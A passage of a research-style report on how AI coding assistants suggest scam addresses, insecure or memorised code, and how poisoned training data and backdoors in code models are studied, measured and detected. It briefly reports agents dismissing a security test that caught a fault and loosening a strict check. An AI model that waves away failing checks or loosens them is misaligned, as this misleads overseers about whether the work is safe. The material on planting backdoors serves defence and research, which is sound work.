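The researchers next built a harder test from the 3,150 requests (1.2% of the total) for which all four models had written code with a flagged address. They kept all 1,159 requests that did not name a known scam site and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Three researchers then checked these by hand and removed 182, such as those that asked for a summary instead of code. This left 1,377 requests, 342 of which name a scam site. About half concern cryptocurrency, and the rest cover subjects such as online shopping, finance and collecting data from websites.

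They gave these requests to seven models released in 2025:

| Model | Code with a flagged address | Requests blocked by a content filter | Flagged share of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
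| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate comes largely from its refusals. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the gap between it and GPT-5 was small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues chose these 1,377 requests because they had already drawn scam addresses from four other models, so the range of 12.9% to 47.3% is a poor guide to everyday use. They describe the results as stress-test rates for this reason. The earlier models' rate on these requests was 100% by construction, so comparing the new figures with those models' 4.24% doesn't show that the 2025 models were up to ten times worse.

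When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the same requests again in November 2025, its rate fell to 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model, but how the requests were selected could also explain part of the drop. Commercial models can vary their answers slightly even at a temperature of zero, so some requests will have passed the first test by luck and failed the second.

### Recalled, guessed or looked up?

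Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated training data on a large scale. Deployed assistants can recall specific strings, as Copilot did when it suggested real credentials. But unlike a key, which is a long random string, a web address is often easy to guess, so an assistant could suggest a scam address without having memorised it.

The paper's worked example, which starts from a scam page for a service that mixes bitcoins to hide where they came from, shows the problem. The request asks for a script that uses the service's programming interface, and it gives the service's name, which is in the form of a web address. All four models added standard parts such as "api" to that name, and the detection services flagged the results. The researchers kept the request partly because the flagged domain differed from the original page's. But a model that had never come across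 the service could have written the same address, and one of the 2025 models marked the address as "assumed" in a comment.

Chen and colleagues also take the agreement between models as a sign that the same scams were in all the companies' training data. In their tests, 2,029 flagged domains (the part of an address that someone registers) appeared in the output of all four earlier models, which three different companies had trained. But the models were answering the same requests, many of which named a site or a brand, so they would often have agreed without having seen the scam before. They agreed much less on complete addresses. All four produced 1,119 of the same ones, while GPT-4o produced 4,713 that no other model did. Models that guessed from a name would produce this pattern, but so would models that remembered a domain and made up the rest.

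The requests that name no scam site give better evidence of recall. The 2025 models responded to them with 1,853 flagged domains, of which 1,105 were on neither of the original lists. The models may have learned these 1,105 from other scam pages in their training data. But such a request can still mention a brand, and a model may then invent an address that a criminal has also thought of.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured how often models invent web addresses. It gave two models released in 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million addresses. Threat databases listed 13,229 of these, or about 0.6%, as malicious. More than a third of the addresses did not work, and among these Unit 42 found about 250,000 unregistered domains.

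The team then monitored those domains. Criminals registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models had produced them. On 8 March 2026, for example, the models generated addresses on a domain similar to the one used by a postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole payment details.

Unit 42 concludes that the models made up these domains, because a model can't have learned from a scam that didn't exist when it was trained. This is convincing for domains first registered after the models' release, but some of the 13,229 flagged addresses could have been in the training data. The argument also doesn't cover two of Unit 42's detailed examples. One domain had an earlier owner, and criminals registered the other in April 2025, two months before the second model's release. Unit 42 also designed its prompts to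 provoke invented addresses, so its percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the criminals as exploiting the models' mistakes. Unit 42's examples don't establish this, because a criminal imitating a bank could think of adding "login" or "business" to its name without asking a model.

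Models also give wrong addresses in response to simpler questions. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Of the 97 domains suggested, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. None of the wrong domains was a scam, but a scammer could have registered any of the unregistered ones and used it for phishing.

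Scam addresses may also come from live search. Netcraft saw the AI search engine Perplexity recommend a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. Search probably explains the 2024 theft, but it doesn't explain the main results of Scam2Prompt, because Chen and colleagues ran those tests without a search tool.

Someone with access to a model's training data could learn more by checking whether an address appears in it. If it doesn't, the model must have got the address from somewhere else or made it up. If it does, they could also see how many pages contained it and when the developer collected them. The model might still have guessed the address, so proving recall would require comparing the model with one trained without those pages. The companies behind most of the tested models don't publish their training data, but researchers could run the comparison on open models whose training data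 is public.

Registration dates would allow an easier test. If a flagged domain was first registered after a model's training data ends, and the model had no search tool, the model must have made up the address. Chen and colleagues instead infer from the models' training dates that the newly discovered scam sites had probably been active for over a year, but this assumes that the models had learned the addresses rather than made them up.

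### Scams, contamination and deliberate poisoning

Even if the models had recalled every flagged address, this would not show that anyone had poisoned them. Scammers build fake exchanges and shops to deceive people, so if a company's web crawler collects their pages, the contamination is incidental.

The scammers behind the 2024 theft may have targeted both people and models. Netcraft found that they had promoted their fake Solana service through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several of their fake GitHub accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures and a believable coding history. Netcraft says the scammers designed these accounts to be picked up by AI training pipelines, but it offers no direct evidence of that intention. Believable accounts also help to persuade human programmers and to gain visibility in search engines. SC Media describes the campaign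 as an attempt to poison the "training data or search functions" of coding assistants, without specifying which.

Netcraft also found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tool use. The developers could have got the code from a model's memory, from an assistant's search, or directly from one of the repositories. Their projects now contain more copies that a later model could learn from, although the developers did not intend to poison anything.

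As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed coding assistant. To confirm one, investigators would need to show that a person planted content to influence a model, that the content entered its training data, and that the assistant's suggestions changed as a result. People have tried to influence training data, as Poison Fountain shows, but the project's effect on any deployed model is unknown. Minnich and colleagues based their warning on research, not on a known attack of this kind.

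The confirmed attacks on users of coding assistants in 2026 used routes other than training data. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how an attacker used a stolen contributor account to add malicious configuration files to a Microsoft project on GitHub. The files stole login details when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June. In October, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed an editor extension that used the Claude Code name and gave attackers lasting access to the user's computer. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer, and the attack did not depend on anything a model had learned.

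These methods may suit attackers better because a malicious file can take effect as soon as someone opens it, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a company to collect the content, train a model on it and release the model. But the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that poisoning has never worked. A developer who received a poisoned suggestion would see an insecure line of code that looks much like an ordinary mistake, and would have no access to the training data to trace its source.

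## What does this mean for developers who rely on suggestions?

Developers have to catch planted faults with the same checks they use for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an assistant suggests a function that unpacks a user-uploaded archive and saves each file under the name given in the archive. If an attacker uploads an archive containing a file whose name points to another folder, the function writes the file there and may overwrite one that the system needs.

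The developer reading the suggestion sees a short loop in which no line looks wrong, because the fault is a missing check on the archive's file names. The function compiles because its syntax and types are correct. The project's tests pass because they unpack an ordinary archive. A colleague reviewing the change could notice the problem by asking what an attacker might upload. A security scanner finds the fault only if one of its rules covers it.

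Scanners miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from Copilot in which researchers checking by hand for particular weaknesses found them in 74% of samples, while the scanner CodeQL found them in only 18%.

### Familiar code gives no sign of its origin

A suggestion in an editor usually appears without a source, and the model fits it to the names and layout of the developer's file. A model can write an insecure line as neatly as a secure one, so an insecure suggestion may lack the clumsy names or messy formatting that people often take as signs of careless work.

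A model's own probabilities don't reliably separate correct code from buggy code, because common bugs can also get a high probability. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects, each of which a programmer had later fixed by changing a single statement. The study gave the models the code before each bug and compared what they wrote next with the bug and with the fix. The largest version of Codex reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. On average, it gave the bugs and the fixes about the same probability, and both were more probable than its other answers.

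Every test came from a place where a human had already made a mistake, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often Codex's suggestions have bugs in general. The bugs Codex repeated had taken developers a median of 265 commits (saved changes to a project) to fix, compared with 106 for the bugs where it wrote the correct version. A bug that survives longer has more time to spread to copies of the project, which may be why the model learned it.

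Codex produced fewer bugs relative to fixes when the prompt included one comment above the code, with 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. Jesse and colleagues generated the comments from the corrected code, so the comments may have hinted at the answer, but comments based on the buggy code also improved the ratio.

### Old mistakes in newer models

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios that involved serious security weaknesses. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues chose risky scenarios, so the 40% doesn't apply to everyday suggestions.

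Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, repeated the test for ordinary bugs with newer models and 546 bugs from Defects4J. GPT-4o's first line was identical to the old bug in 152 cases and to the fix in 151. Another 32 of its lines were closer to the bug than to the fix, so 83% of its buggy lines were exact copies of the old bug. For Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, the figure was 15%.

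The exact copies suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the buggy versions, but there was no control model to confirm it. A model could also easily produce some of the bugs without having memorised them. In one, a programmer had written `p1` where the code needed `p2`, and a model could make the same mistake by continuing a pattern from the lines above.

Current models write secure code more often than older ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short functions, with 100 attempts at each. Every function involved an operation with a known security risk, but the request didn't mention security. The researchers checked whether each program worked, then ran it on an input designed to exploit the weakness. Among the companies' newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1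 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 18 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's.

Upgrading to a newer model can leave some weaknesses almost unchanged and introduce others that the previous model didn't have. Almost every model copied outside input into a log file without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. In another task, the earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, but the newest ones let the user supply a search pattern that can take the computer an extremely long time to process.

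The design of a library can matter as much as the choice of model. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73% of the working programs in Go were vulnerable, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library does not run unless the programmer names an algorithm, so nearly all the Python programs used a safe one.

A harder benchmark gives much worse results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the surrounding code for coding agents to write again. They made three tasks from each vulnerability: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but included nothing about security. The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but working and secure code for only 16.4% to 25.1%.

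Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote working but insecure code in 13% of attempts at the short functions and in about 64% of the tasks from real projects. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so their rate, like the 40% from 2021, isn't typical of everyday programming.

Suggestions can also be out of date. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that training data contains code written for many versions of a library. A model may keep suggesting functions that the library's developers have since replaced. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used such functions 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries. On another benchmark, which asks for code that suits a particular library version, the best models succeeded only 48% to 51% of the time. A developer can't spot this fault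 from the code alone, because the code may have been correct when its author wrote it.

### Copying a flaw or failing to foresee an attack

An insecure suggestion may be a copy of a flawed original, or it may be new code that the model wrote without protecting against a possible attack. Wu and colleagues had security experts read 20 failed attempts by each agent to find the causes. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had removed the original code from the test environment. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score but also the most word-for-word copies of the original projects, including their vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol also often reproduced the original from memory, and occasionally loosened a strict check when it did.

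Kimi K3 failed in another way. It tended to treat the instructions as a complete list of what the code needed, and left out any protection that wasn't in them.

Copying probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Of the 150 vulnerabilities, 115 came from public records, while experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' code, which probably wasn't in the models' training data. The agents wrote working, secure code for about 22% of the public tasks and 18% of the company tasks. If memorised flaws were the main cause, the agents should have done better on the company tasks. The comparison is rough, because the company tasks were all in Java and included more of the weaknesses that agents rarely avoid in any language.

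The results for each type of weakness fit this pattern. The agents succeeded most often with memory errors (34%), which can be prevented with a local check that careful programmers include anyway. They almost never succeeded when the code had to withhold sensitive information (0.7%) or refuse to contact certain network addresses (2.4%). Those tasks require a programmer to work out who will use the software and what an attacker might try.

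The researchers also reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol then produced working, secure code 46.2% of the time, up from 24.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only about one percentage point. So GPT-5.6 Sol could avoid many of the flaws it had introduced without the reminder. The reminder made little difference in the two weakest categories. *SecureForge* (2026) also reports that leading models write insecure code even when users explicitly ask for secure code.

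### Developers with a poisoned assistant

The harm from an insecure suggestion depends on whether the developer accepts it. Oh and colleagues studied this with a survey and an experiment.

About nine in ten of the survey's 238 participants were students, although most had done paid programming work. Half said they often or always trusted tools that complete code as they type, but only 12% said this of tools that write code from a description. Just three people gave security as a reason for distrust. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 92% had not heard of poisoning attacks.

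For the experiment, the researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, including 12 who worked in security. Ten used a poisoned completion tool, ten used a poisoned tool that generated code from a description, and ten had no assistant. The tools ran inside a normal code editor and used a 6.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure examples. The triggers were ordinary terms that fitted into a request for help. Nobody told the participants that the tools were poisoned.

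Each developer had three tasks in Python:

1. Encrypt social security numbers. The tools suggested a fixed key written into the code, along with ECB, the insecure encryption mode that Schuster and colleagues had also used.
2. Fetch student records from a database. The suggested query allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text.
3. Look up the network address of a website. The suggested code let an attacker run other commands on the computer.

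The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with each fault. The numbers in brackets show how many of them took the fault from the tool's suggestion.

| Fault | Generation tool | Completion tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Insecure encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
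| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The planted faults ended up in the final code in 33 of 40 possible cases with the generation tool and 13 of 40 with the completion tool. Most developers using the completion tool began by searching the web, and when they pasted in a complete example, there was no code left for the tool to suggest. Those using the generation tool usually started from its code, skimmed the logic and checked that the output was right.

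One developer in the completion group first chose a secure encryption mode, then ran into an unrelated error. While fixing it, the developer accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB without question. Security specialists did no better overall than the others. None of the eight who had a tool used a secure key, and some said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time they had.

The database task shows why the control group matters. Nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote a vulnerable query, so the poisoning added nothing there. The same group did much better on the third task, but mostly because the function they used was secure by default.

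The biggest limitation is that no group used a clean assistant, so some of the difference between the groups may come from having any assistant rather than from the poisoning. The groups were also small, the tasks had no consequences for the participants' real work, and nobody reviewed or scanned the code afterwards. The poisoned model made the insecure suggestion whenever the trigger appeared, whereas many of the backdoors in larger models worked only some of the time.

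Other evidence on how people check suggestions is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. But Oh and colleagues also cite a study by Sandoval and colleagues in which an assistant did not lead students to write serious security bugs more often. Both experiments used assistants that are now several years old. More recently, Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a review which found that beginners overestimate how reliable AI output is and spend less time checking it.

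Some insecure suggestions end up in published code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a study that found 43 categories of security weakness in public GitHub code generated by Copilot, CodeWhisperer and Codeium.

### When an agent writes and runs the code

A developer who accepts suggestions one at a time can read each one first. An agent may change many files before anyone looks, and the developer may check only whether the result works. The agent can also run code before a person has seen it, and if it runs a harmful command, reviewing the finished code is too late to prevent the damage. In the 2024 wallet theft, the trader could have read the script before running it.

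On the other hand, agents check more for themselves. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes how they can compile a program, read the error messages and test how it behaves. This checking fits the high rates of working code in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. It should catch many ordinary bugs, but an agent's tests mostly cover what the user asked for.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, Kimi K3 had to rewrite the part of a program that imports uploaded archives. It read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines, compiled the whole project and ran 27 checks on its work. The checks revealed a bug in the handling of damaged archives, which it fixed before increasing the number of checks to 33. The code then passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used a standard function for reading data files that also lets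 a malicious file create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe alternative.

Taking more steps didn't make the agents' code more secure. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and produced the most secure solutions, while three of the others took about twice as many steps. Sometimes an agent found a problem and left it in place. When one of its own tests revealed a security fault, Kimi K3 tended to treat the test as too strict.

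Agents can also pick up flaws from the project they are working on. They search the existing code for functions to reuse, and if one is insecure, the new code may be too. A flaw can therefore spread through a project without the model having memorised it. Wu and colleagues found that agents wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a larger part of a project as when they filled a gap in an existing file. The researchers suggest that the code around a gap leads the agent back to the original, vulnerable design.

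A second model might catch some of what the first one misses. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced working, secure code, compared with 25% for the best single agent. A developer choosing among the agents' solutions could reach 44% at most, and would have to find the secure ones without the hidden tests that the benchmark used to identify them.

### Copied code and its licence

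A word-for-word match can also create a legal duty. Most open-source licences let others reuse code on certain conditions, commonly that every copy include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. A developer who publishes a substantial copied passage without them may be breaking the licence, even if the assistant never showed the notice. Finding the right notice can be difficult when the same passage appears in many public files, as it usually did in GitHub's test of Copilot. In 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their code without attribution. On 16 September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim under a law against removing copyright information. The court reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy (Miller,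 2026, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief against the claim, welcomed the decision (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). The appeal did not cover the programmers' two claims for breach of contract, and the ruling doesn't free developers from the licences of code they copy.

### How many harmful suggestions get through?

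A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the number of harmful suggestions that reach a project:

$$H = N \times f \times a \times m$$

Here $N$ is the number of suggestions, $f$ is the share that are harmful, $a$ is the share of those that developers accept, and $m$ is the share of the accepted ones that tests and reviewers miss. All the inputs in this table are illustrative, for one team over one month:

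| | Ordinary faults, editor suggestions | Ordinary faults, agent changes | One planted pattern, editor suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suggestions or changes | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share harmful | 1% | 4% | 0.001% |
| Share accepted | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Share missed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful ones that get through | 15 | 9 | 0.015 |

The agent makes fewer changes, but each is larger, so the example gives it a higher fault rate. The example also assumes that developers accept most of what an agent produces.

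The acceptance rate has to be the rate for harmful suggestions, which may differ from the rate for all suggestions. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the planted faults reached the final code about 80% of the time with the generation tool. Using 80% in the first column would raise the result from 15 to 40. A scanner that caught a quarter of the remaining faults, roughly CodeQL's share in the Copilot test, would lower the 15 to about 11. This assumes that the scanner catches the faults reviewers miss as often as it catches other faults, which may be optimistic if both overlook the same ones.

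At a rate of 0.015 a month, a single team would merge the planted pattern about once every five and a half years. But 10,000 similar teams using the same model would merge about 150 copies a month, and the attacker would already know how to exploit each one.

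## Do measures against memorisation also stop poisoning?

Companies that train and run code-suggestion models already take some measures against copying. These may work less well against planted patterns, because changing one token means a long passage is no longer an exact copy but may leave a short payload intact.

### Removing duplicates

Textual deduplication finds files that consist mostly of the same text. A common method lists every run of five tokens in each file and measures how far two lists overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs, the overlap is

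$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and the software drops one of the files if $J$ exceeds a threshold. Semantic deduplication instead drops one of any two files that a model rates as nearly the same in meaning.

Models memorise a passage more often when they see more copies of it, so removing copies should reduce verbatim copying. Duplicate counts from Meeus and colleagues suggest how much removing textual or semantic near-duplicates might help. If we pick at random one function that the larger OLMo-3 model reproduced almost word for word and one that it did not, the first has more textual near-duplicates in the training data 87% to 93% of the time, depending on the programming language. In the same comparison for functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different code, the reproduced function has more semantic near-duplicates only 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

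Semantic deduplication is a less certain remedy for functional copying than textual deduplication is for verbatim copying. Meeus and colleagues recommend it, but they did not train a model on data cleaned this way, and they leave open how similar two functions should be before a developer removes one. A strict rule could remove variety that a model needs to learn a technique, since even the Python functions that OLMo-3 did not reproduce had about 14 semantic near-duplicates each.

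Both methods compare whole files, so varied poison documents may pass them. Suppose two 400-token files from unrelated programs share only a planted 20-token passage. They have 16 of 776 distinct five-token runs in common, an overlap of 2%, and Meeus and colleagues counted files as near-duplicates only from 40%. The files also differ in meaning, since one might be a web server and the other a game. Semantic deduplication might do better against poison that repeatedly states the same rule in prose, like the documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, but that experiment did not include this method.

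Deduplication could strengthen a planted pattern. In the earlier counting example, ten honest files and 40 planted ones shared a project context, so the insecure option accounted for 80% of the cases. Suppose the honest files are versions of one another and deduplication keeps only one, but the planted files differ enough that all 40 remain. The insecure share then rises to 40 in 41, or about 98%.

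### Filters that match suggestions with public code

A company can also compare each suggestion with public code before the developer sees it. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), Copilot gained an option in June 2022 to block suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. In August 2023, GitHub began testing an alternative that shows the suggestion with every repository where the code appears (GitHub, 2023). When GitHub released this feature more widely, it limited the search through billions of files to 10 to 20 milliseconds.

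According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot's filter compares a suggestion, with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot then discards a match or offers it with a reference, which gives the address of the matching file and its licence, if Copilot found one. With blocking on, Copilot also hides near matches, according to Microsoft (2024). Some Copilot products cannot block matches and only show references.

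The filter has several gaps. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. It may also lack code that the owner deleted before the last refresh, although a model trained on that code can still reproduce it. For suggestions in the editor, Copilot logs a reference only after the developer accepts the code, and it doesn't check suggestions that the developer has altered. For the cloud agent, the references appear in a session log, so a developer who looks only at the finished code may never see them.

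GitHub reports that the filter flags less than 1% of suggestions as matches. Its documentation gives no figure for the share of copied code the filter catches.

If the repository containing the parcel function from the first section is in the index, an exact copy of the function's nine lines is long enough for the filter to match. Renaming `fee` and `rates` changes nearly every line, so no stretch of 150 characters stays the same, and it is unclear whether the result still counts as a near match. The version that calculates the same prices another way has no long stretch in common with the original and would almost certainly pass the filter.

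A planted option would usually pass as well, because it is short and the code around it is the developer's own. If a longer payload matches, the reference could help a developer trace it to a suspicious repository. But harmless code matches too, and the licence and address don't show whether the code is safe.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. Take two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and a training procedure $M$ that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

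$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small number and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy setting. Ignoring $\delta$, one example can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7 times at $\varepsilon=1$, and about 22,000 times at $\varepsilon=10$.

To achieve this, the training software works out separately how each example would change the model's parameters. If that change, $g$, is larger than a fixed limit $C$, the software scales it down:

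$$g\;\to\; g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

It then averages the changes in a batch and adds random noise, which hides what any one example contributed.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, from December 2025, tested this on six open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model both without differential privacy and with it, at each of the three values of $\varepsilon$ above. The training data came from 25 popular Python repositories created after the newest model's release, so the models could not have seen them before. The researchers took 3,000 snippets, each 100 tokens long, gave each model the first half of each snippet, and sampled five continuations. They counted a snippet as memorised if any of the five matched the second half exactly or came close on a score that compares structure as well as text. They left out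 snippets that a model could complete before fine-tuning.

Even the weakest setting, $\varepsilon=10$, reduced memorisation sharply. The rate fell by about 70% for licence texts and by nearly 100% for import statements, but by only about 20% for control flow, such as loops and conditions. Stronger settings reduced memorisation little further. The licence figure is based on only about 21 snippets, 0.7% of the total. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon=10$ is too loose to explain the reduction, so the scaling and the noise must work much better in practice than it implies.

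The models' predictions on new code became slightly worse. Their scores did not fall significantly on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, or on 45 problems based on the training repositories. But the statistical test compared only six models, and with six pairs the result can be significant only if all six change in the same direction, so a modest loss of ability could have gone undetected. Training time and energy use did not rise significantly either, but a modest increase could have gone undetected for the same reason.

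The researchers did not check whether the models wrote different code that behaved like the training functions. The small reduction for control flow, which holds much of a program's logic, suggests that this kind of copying may be harder to prevent this way.

They did not test poisoning either. In theory, the protection weakens quickly when a poisoner controls several documents. For $k$ documents, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so 250 documents at $\varepsilon=0.1$ could make a result up to 72 billion times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many examples have in common, including a pattern planted in many files. In practice, scaling down each file's contribution might still weaken a planted pattern, just as it reduced copying more than the theory guarantees. It could also weaken what a model learns about an obscure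 but legitimate library, and a general test like HumanEval would not reveal that loss.

### Training a finished model not to copy

Developers can also leave the training data alone and discourage copying afterwards. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained language models to prefer a paraphrase to the memorised original. (This is a different group from the one behind Scam2Prompt.) They gave each model the opening of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. Another model reworded each passage, and the training then minimised

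$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original passage, $y$ is the paraphrase, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy made before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original.

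The table compares ParaPO with an "unlearning" method that directly lowers the probability of a chosen set of texts, here the books used in the test. All figures are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Test | Original model | After unlearning the books | After ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages copied | 33.4 | 28.3 | 21.6 |
| Book passages copied | 15.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Overlap with web text and books in creative writing | 17.3 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
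| General knowledge | 64.0 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics | 58.0 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Famous texts quoted correctly | 26.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |

Unlearning removed the chosen books but had little effect on other texts, while ParaPO reduced copying even of texts that were not in its training set. However, the model trained with ParaPO lost some general ability and nearly all of its ability to quote. The second Llama-based model in the study, Tulu3-8B, kept its ability to quote when the researchers trained it with instructions that either allowed or forbade copying. With copying allowed, it quoted 27.5% of the texts correctly, compared with 28.0% originally. With copying forbidden, it copied 7.6% of the web passages instead of 19.9%, though it also followed other instructions less well. Since allowing copying brings the quotations back, the memorised text must still be in the model.

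ParaPO's tests used prose. On code, training a model to prefer rewording could turn verbatim copying into functional copying, because a good paraphrase of a pricing function computes the same prices.

Meeus and colleagues avoided this problem in their suppression tests, which covered 275 Python functions that the larger OLMo-3 model had memorised, 65 as text and 210 as behaviour. One method only trained the model against the memorised versions. Three others also trained it towards an alternative, which was either the control model's answer, a different answer from OLMo-3 itself, or a rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's main text describes the rewrites as functionally equivalent, but the researchers' instructions, printed in the appendix, were to use different logic, and they rejected any rewrite that matched the original on more than 20% of the test inputs.

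All the methods reduced both kinds of copying, but all lowered the model's usefulness score. This score is the average of two programming tests and the model's agreement with its earlier answers on other code, with the original model at 1. The control model, which had not been through the extra training, scored 0.65. Making the memorised versions less likely could bring copying down to the control's level, but usefulness fell to about 0.75. The rewrites kept usefulness above 0.9 and reduced copying less, though still substantially. Because a third of the score measures agreement with earlier answers, some of the loss may reflect different wording rather than worse programming.

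Functional copying fell faster than verbatim copying, but this may partly be because one altered condition can make a function fail the behavioural test while most of the original logic remains. The researchers also tested suppression on the same 275 functions they had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the model copies other functions less. A developer also needs a list of memorised functions before starting.

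Needing that list is the main obstacle to using these methods against poisoning. A developer who knows the payload can train the model against it, but a hidden backdoor is dangerous because the developer doesn't know the payload. ParaPO needs no such list, but rewording an insecure line leaves it insecure. None of these tests included a planted pattern.

### Using memorisation to find a backdoor

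Memorisation can also help the defender, because a model that has memorised its poison documents may reproduce them, including the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner on this idea in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They fine-tuned 12 copies of a small model on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples, then had them generate text from an almost empty prompt. The training examples that appeared most often in the output all contained the trigger.

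The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It works in four steps:

1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different decoding settings to get varied output.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It removes standard text and exact repeats, groups similar outputs, and collects the fragments that occur in at least a third of the largest group.
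3. **Score each fragment.** It places pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. The ten pieces with the most trigger-like reactions go on to the last step.
4. **Test the candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each piece. A large enough change marks the model as backdoored.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed in backdoored models. For a candidate $x$, averaged over several questions, it is

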